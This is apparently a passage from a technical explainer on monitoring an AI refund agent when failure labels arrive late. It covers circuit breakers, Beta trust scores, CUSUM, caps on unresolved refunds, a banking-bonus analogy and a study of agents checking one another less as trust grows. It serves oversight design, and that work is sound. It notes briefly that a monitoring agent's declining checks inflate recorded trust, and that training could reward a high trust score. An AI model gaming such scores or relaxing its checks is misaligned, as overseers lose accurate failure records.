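Customers report half of the failures, and about half of those reports arrive within a week, so a breaker that uses week-old actions counts only about a quarter of the failures. The latest 50 actions span only about eight hours, so hardly any customers have complained about them yet.

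The breaker also stops a healthy agent too often. Each block of 50 actions carries a 5% chance of a false stop, and the agent completes 20 blocks a week, so it is wrongly stopped about once a week. Checking after every action would cause more false stops.

Lowering the limit helps a little. In normal work, customers will have reported failures in only 1% of week-old actions, so the shop could stop the agent at three failures instead of five. The breaker would then trip falsely in 1.4% of blocks. It would still catch the breakdown in only 46%, because 50 actions with a quarter of their failure labels provide too little information.

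### Pending actions as successes, failures or neither

Every rule for computing a failure rate must specify how to treat pending actions. Over the last ten weeks, the refund agent took 10,000 actions, of which 400 failed, at a steady rate of 4%. Customers have reported 171 of those failures so far. With a 30-day waiting window, about 4,230 actions are still pending because they are less than 30 days old and have drawn no complaint.

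| Treatment of pending actions | Estimated failure rate | Who bears the error |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as successes | 1.7% | Customers, because the agent gets more freedom than it has earned |
| Count them as failures | 44% | The shop, whose staff must approve work that was mostly fine |
| Leave them out | 3.0% | New agents and their developers, because failures count at once and successes only after 30 days |
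| Leave out every action under 30 days old, even if a customer has reported it | 2.0% | Customers, because the shop reacts to new problems up to 30 days late |

The true failure rate is 4%, but customers report only half of the failures, so a method that relies on complaints should estimate 2%. Leaving out pending actions gives a figure closer to 4%, but only because this error raises the estimate and partly offsets the unreported failures.

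Circuit breakers and trust scores need different rules for recent actions. A circuit breaker that ignores recent failures can't stop an agent that suddenly starts failing. If a trust score counts recent actions as successes because no one has reported a failure yet, the agent's score rises before anyone knows whether those actions succeeded.

### A trust score with fractional counts

A *Beta score*, which Jøsang and Ismail proposed in 2002, keeps a total $S$ for successes and a total $F$ for failures. The score is

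$$\text{trust} = \frac{S+1}{S+F+2}.$$

This is the mean of a Beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each success rate is given the two totals. A new agent starts at 0.5.

The totals don't have to be whole numbers. *MiniRep* (2026), a paper on combining answers from agents that debate a question, describes a Beta score that splits each answer between the totals according to its quality. The shop can likewise add an action's probability of failure to $F$ and the rest to $S$.

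Suppose the agent has 96 successes and 4 failures, which gives a score of 0.951. A customer disputes the next refund, and based on the evidence so far, the chance of failure is 71%. The shop adds 0.71 to $F$ and 0.29 to $S$, so the score falls to 0.945. When the dispute ends, the shop removes those fractions and adds 1 to $F$ if the refund was a failure, which makes the score 0.942, or 1 to $S$ if it was a success, which makes it 0.951. The order in which labels arrive doesn't matter, because the score depends only on the totals.

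AgentCap's score is harder to correct because each update multiplies the previous score. Suppose a wrong label cuts the score from 0.80 to 0.56, and 50 normal outcomes raise it to 0.73 before anyone notices the mistake. With the right label, the score would be 0.88, but the shop can work that out only by replaying all 51 outcomes in order, so it needs a dated log of every label and every change. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) also requires a reputation system to keep both a score's history and its current value.

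Fractional counts can make the shop overconfident. If it knows nothing yet about 1,000 new actions and assumes the usual 4% failure rate, it adds 40 to $F$ and 960 to $S$. The score then looks as certain as if someone had checked all 1,000 actions. If an update to the agent has just doubled its failure rate, the score will not show the increase.

To avoid this, the shop can weight each action by the chance that a failure would have been discovered by now. Customers report a quarter of failures within a week, so a week-old action with no other evidence counts as a quarter of an observation. A thousand such actions then count as about 252 observations, including the 10 failures that customers have reported on average. The score is 0.956, close to the true success rate of 96%, and the total shows how little evidence supports it. This shortcut works when failures are rare and the shop knows what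 share of failures customers report and how long the reports take.

The amount of evidence matters for promotion. An agent with 20 successes and no failures scores 0.955, slightly higher than an agent with 954 successes and 46 failures. But there is a 5% chance that the first agent's true success rate is below 87%, while for the second agent the same 5% threshold is 94%. Basing promotion on this lower figure instead of the average prevents an agent from ranking higher just because its record is too short to show its failures.

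Old evidence should also count for less, since agents change. A *forgetting factor* is a number slightly below 1 that multiplies both totals at each update. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), a study of negotiating language models, uses a factor that keeps the total evidence below 10, so its scores always stay between 1/12 and 11/12. For the refund agent, even a perfect record would then imply a failure rate of more than 8%, which would make failure rates of 4% and 0.4% impossible to tell apart.

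A factor of 0.999 per action would keep about 1,000 actions' worth of evidence, but it discounts old evidence too quickly for labels that arrive after ten days. By then the agent has taken about 1,430 more actions, so the late failure would count for only 24% as much as a fresh one. With a factor of 0.9999, it would count for 87%. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* gives the general rule that a system should time its rewards by the slowest relevant signal.

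*Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) proposes that when an agent's model version changes, earlier evidence should expire and the agent should be checked again. The shop must then assign each late report to the version that took the action. Otherwise, complaints about the old version will lower the new one's score and could trip its breaker.

### Quick stops and slow promotions

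Stopping an agent for an hour by mistake usually does much less harm than leaving a faulty one running for a week. The shop can therefore restrict an agent on early evidence, such as a broken rule, a failed state check or a burst of repeat contacts, and require mature labels before giving it more freedom.

A fast check improves the breaker even if it misses some failures. Suppose an automatic comparison with the payment record immediately catches half of the failures and raises no false alarms. During the breakdown, it would flag 10% of actions, and the breaker would trip in 57% of blocks instead of 11%, without a week's delay. Lowering the limit to four failures would raise the 57% to 75%, but would also stop the agent in 1.8% of normal blocks.

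Weaker warning signs can miss a decline entirely. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulated a classifier for mental-health data whose precision, the share of its positive verdicts that are right, fell from 0.78 to below 0.70. Monitors that watched only the incoming data gave no reliable warning. A monitor that compared verdicts with the truth raised an alarm soon after the decline began when labels were instant. When labels took months to years, a realistic delay in that field, it raised none before the simulation ended. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) calls the time before labels arrive a "blind period" and notes that a popular warning threshold in finance has no known error rate. The shop should test each early signal against mature labels before relying on it.

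*The Digital Apprentice*'s rules are asymmetric in the same way. The system demotes an agent automatically when its quality drops, but promotion requires evidence and a person's recorded approval. The paper also warns that a low correction rate may mean that reviewers have stopped checking carefully, and recommends planting test cases to find out. One of its promotion conditions needs repair because it requires an agent's correction rate to be lower than it was three review periods earlier, so an agent that has never needed a correction can't qualify.

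A breaker can also stop only part of an agent's work. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026), on agents that repair computer networks, gives each category of incident its own breaker and adds a global one. If cancellations make up a tenth of the refund agent's work, and their failure rate alone rises to 20%, the overall failure rate rises to only 5.6%. Even with perfect labels, a general breaker then trips in only 15% of blocks. A breaker for cancellations trips in 98% of blocks, but the agent takes half a week to make 50 cancellations.

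### A limit on unresolved actions

A cap on unresolved actions limits the damage an agent can do before labels arrive. Trust scores and breakers can't do this because they react to labels. The cap applies to both the number of unresolved actions and their total monetary value, and once the agent reaches either limit, a person must approve further actions.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes a similar limit, a cap on transaction value for less trusted agents. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), on agents that manage servers, limits an agent's spending and how many changes it can make in a given period. Its circuit breaker hands the problem to a person if a change doesn't improve the signal that prompted it. Unlike a weekly budget, a cap on unresolved actions automatically allows fewer new actions when labels are slow.

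Suppose the shop allows at most 500 unresolved refunds at a time, each for $80. If the agent breaks and fails 20% of the time, at most about 100 unresolved refunds will be failures, worth $8,000. But if every refund stays unresolved for 30 days, the agent can make only 17 a day instead of its normal 143.

Faster verification raises that limit. If a next-day payment check resolves 95% of refunds and the others wait 30 days, the average wait is about 2.5 days. The agent can then do all its work with about 350 refunds unresolved at a time. The check has to be accurate, because a failure it wrongly clears no longer counts toward the cap. The shop could let cleared refunds use a small part of the allowance until the waiting window closes.

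The shop should limit both the number and the total value of the agent's unresolved actions. If it limited only the number, an $8,000 refund would count the same as an $80 one. If it limited only the value, the agent could cancel thousands of free subscriptions. The shop can then set the limits according to how much it trusts the agent, and it will know how much more money is at risk when it raises the agent's limit to 600 unresolved refunds.

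### CUSUM

A breaker with a fixed window forgets everything outside it and gives all failures inside it the same weight. *CUSUM*, short for cumulative sum, instead keeps a running total of the evidence that something has changed. After each observation $X_t$, it computes

$$C_t = \max\left(0,\; C_{t-1} + \log\frac{p_1(X_t)}{p_0(X_t)}\right),$$

where $p_0$ is the probability of that observation in normal work and $p_1$ its probability after a breakdown. It raises an alarm when $C_t$ reaches a set limit. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which applies the method to false statements by language models, notes that CUSUM attains the theoretical lower bound on the delay before detection.

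For the refund agent, with failure rates of 4% and 20%, a failure adds $\log(0.20/0.04) = 1.61$ to the score and a success subtracts 0.18. Dividing both by 0.18 and rounding gives a score that someone could keep by hand, adding nine points for a failure, subtracting one for a success and never going below zero.

| Alarm limit | Average actions before an alarm, at a 20% failure rate | Average actions between false alarms, at 4% |
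|---|---|---|
| 25 points | 23 | 1,240 |
| 34 points | 32 | 6,400 |

With the higher limit, the shop detects the breakdown after about a quarter of a day's work and gets a false alarm about every six weeks. The original breaker gave a false alarm about once a week. Both figures assume that every failure gets a label immediately.

*You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) uses CUSUM to detect declines in the accuracy of companies that run language models for others, once they have passed an initial accuracy test. The time to detect a decline grows with the inverse square of its size, so a drop half as large takes four times as long to detect. CUSUM will therefore be slow to detect a rise in the refund agent's failure rate from 4% to 5%.

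Incomplete labels also slow the alarm. If the shop uses only customer reports on week-old actions, it should compare recorded rates of 1% and 5% instead of 4% and 20%. Each action provides about a quarter as much information, so the alarm needs roughly four times as many actions, plus the week of waiting. It still takes only about eight days in total, because CUSUM combines evidence from many more than 50 actions.

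The shop can also monitor all reports as they arrive. It normally gets 20 a week. In the first week after the breakdown it would get about 42, a difference too large to be chance. After three days it would have 13 instead of 9, which could easily be chance. Before it stops the agent, the shop should check when the reported actions took place, because a holiday sale or a new complaint form can also double the number of reports.

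The same idea can test the probabilities in the trust score. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) describes a CUSUM that raises an alarm when events stop matching the predicted probabilities. If the shop's evaluator gives a group of refunds a 10% chance of failure and 20% of them turn out to be failures, the shop should correct the evaluator and recompute the scores that relied on it.

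### How a stopped agent can recover

A stopped agent takes no actions, so it produces no outcomes that could show whether it has recovered. Researchers call it *selective labels* when a decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives the example of bail, where a judge learns whether a defendant reoffends before trial only if the defendant is released. It also shows that a model trained only on accepted cases can settle on a bad rule that looks perfect on the data it has.

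The shop's approval gate can create the same problem for single actions. If it blocks every refund that seems risky, nobody learns which ones would have been fine. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) proposes either letting some low-rated actions through at random or auditing a random share of the blocked ones. The rate has to be known and must not depend on the gate's ratings. The audit is safer for refunds. A person could examine a random one in 20 blocked refunds and decide whether each refund was correct, and the shop could count each result 20 times when it estimates how often the gate is wrong.

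A stopped agent needs a limited number of trial actions, and a person has to verify each one directly. Requiring a perfect result would be too strict. An agent that is back to a 4% failure rate would get through 20 trials without a failure only 44% of the time. The shop could instead run 30 trials and allow up to two failures:

| Agent's true failure rate | How the shop labels the trials | Chance of passing |
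|---|---|---|
| 4% | A person verifies every refund | 88% |
| 20% | A person verifies every refund | 4% |
| 20% | Customer reports after one week | 81% |

If the shop relied only on customer reports, four out of five broken agents would return to work. The 30 trials should be a random sample of ordinary cases, because an agent that passes on easy refunds may still fail on difficult ones. Requiring approval before each payment would prevent most of the harm and still give the shop a label for each refund the agent proposes.

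Tests outside live work can also help. In the simulated labor market of *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025), an agent that nobody hires can still change its reputation by training and taking a benchmark test. The shop could use such a test to decide when to begin trials, but it would need live outcomes before restoring full access, since a test can't include every fault in its real systems.

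### Deferred bonuses in UK banks

For more than a decade, UK banks have held back rewards until outcomes become clearer. Before the 2008 financial crisis, many bankers received bonuses for profits that later turned into losses. Regulators now require banks to delay part of a large bonus and to be able to reduce it before payment (*malus*) or recover it afterwards (*clawback*).

In *PS21/25* (2025), the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, cut the minimum deferral period for bonuses to four years for all staff under the deferral rules. The minimum had been as long as seven years for some senior managers. Banks must defer at least 40% of a bonus up to £660,000 and 60% of anything above that, so they hold back at least £468,000 of a £1 million bonus. They may release the deferred amount in equal yearly parts. Under the PRA Rulebook, banks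 can claw back a bonus for at least seven years after the award, and can extend that to ten years for a senior manager if an investigation is under way.

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) based the four years partly on how long problems take to surface. In its analysis, people discovered 70% of adverse outcomes within four years of the decision and less than half within three. For the refund agent, 70% of eventual reports arrive within 12 days. A shop that copied the banking rule would hold back part of a promotion for at least 12 days, release it in steps and keep the power to reverse it for longer. The PRA also expects banks to freeze an award while an investigation is open, which resembles keeping a disputed action out of the evidence for promotion.

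Three in ten adverse outcomes still appear after the deferral period, when the bank would have to recover money that the employee may have spent. Banks also use their powers unevenly. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *CP16/24* (2024), in 80% of the cases where banks cut some employees' bonuses after a failure, no senior manager lost anything. A shop could make the same mistake by lowering the refund agent's trust score when the fault lay in a manager's instructions.

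Deferring bankers' pay may not make them more careful. *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2021) points out that shareholders, who design bankers' pay, can respond to deferral rules by changing salaries or the size of bonuses. In the paper's theoretical model, moderate deferral reliably reduces risk only when bankers have attractive job offers elsewhere, and very long deferral always backfires. The paper favors rules that make shareholders put more of their own money at risk, since shareholders would then want safer decisions.

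Delaying an AI agent's promotion mainly gives the shop better information. It probably won't make the agent behave better, since the agent isn't paid a bonus, unless its training rewards a high trust score. But the objection does apply to the people who run the agent. If a manager's targets depend on fast refunds, a longer probation may only lead people to approve refunds without reading them. A cap on unresolved refunds, with the losses charged to that manager's budget, is closer to what Hoffmann and colleagues recommend.

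### How AI agents change their checking of a partner

Agents that work together also decide how much to check one another. In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Chen (2026) tested this with six language models in a survival game. Each of four agents holds one part of a password. An agent can spend a coin to check another's part, or submit a password to help everyone escape. A wrong password kills the agent that submits it, and if nobody submits a password, a random agent dies. Three agents ran on the model under test, and a script controlled whether the fourth gave right or wrong answers.

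Chen measured trust by how much less a model checked than a version of itself with no memory of earlier games. These are the average numbers of checks per game, for all partners together:

| Model | No memory | Fourth agent always right | Fourth agent wrong in the first game only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
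| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 |

The four larger models checked a reliable team about 60% to 85% less. One early failure eliminated that reduction for Gemini 3.1 Pro but did not change how often Claude Sonnet checked. GPT-5.1 directed 48% of its checks at the agent that had failed, up from 7% without memory, while the two Claude models kept spreading theirs across the whole team.

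Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus directed a larger share of their checks at the culprit when its two failures were consecutive than when they were four games apart. The share was 57% versus 24% for Sonnet and 53% versus 37% for Opus, while the total number of checks hardly changed. When the two consecutive failures came in the fourth and fifth games, the share for Opus was only 27%, but that average includes three games before anything had gone wrong. A Beta score without forgetting would be the same in all these cases. CUSUM reacts more strongly to clustered failures than to spread-out ones if there are enough successes between the spread-out failures to bring its total back to zero.

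More checking didn't make the agents safer in this game. Gemini 2.5 Flash checked the most but had the lowest survival rate, 44% across the games with failures, compared with 84% for GPT-5.1. Almost all its deaths happened because nobody submitted a password. Delay carries a heavy penalty in the game, though, while a shop can usually postpone a refund. Chen ran each failure pattern only ten times per model, using simple arithmetic puzzles, and newer models may behave differently.

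For outcome labels, the drop in checking matters most. Suppose a second agent checks all 1,000 refunds the refund agent handles each week and finds 30 failures. If the second agent comes to trust the refund agent and checks 70% fewer refunds, it will find about nine. The recorded failure rate will fall from 3% to 0.9%, and the trust score will rise, although the refund agent's work is the same. The shop should therefore set the checking rate itself, choose which refunds to check at random, and divide the failures found by the number of refunds checked.
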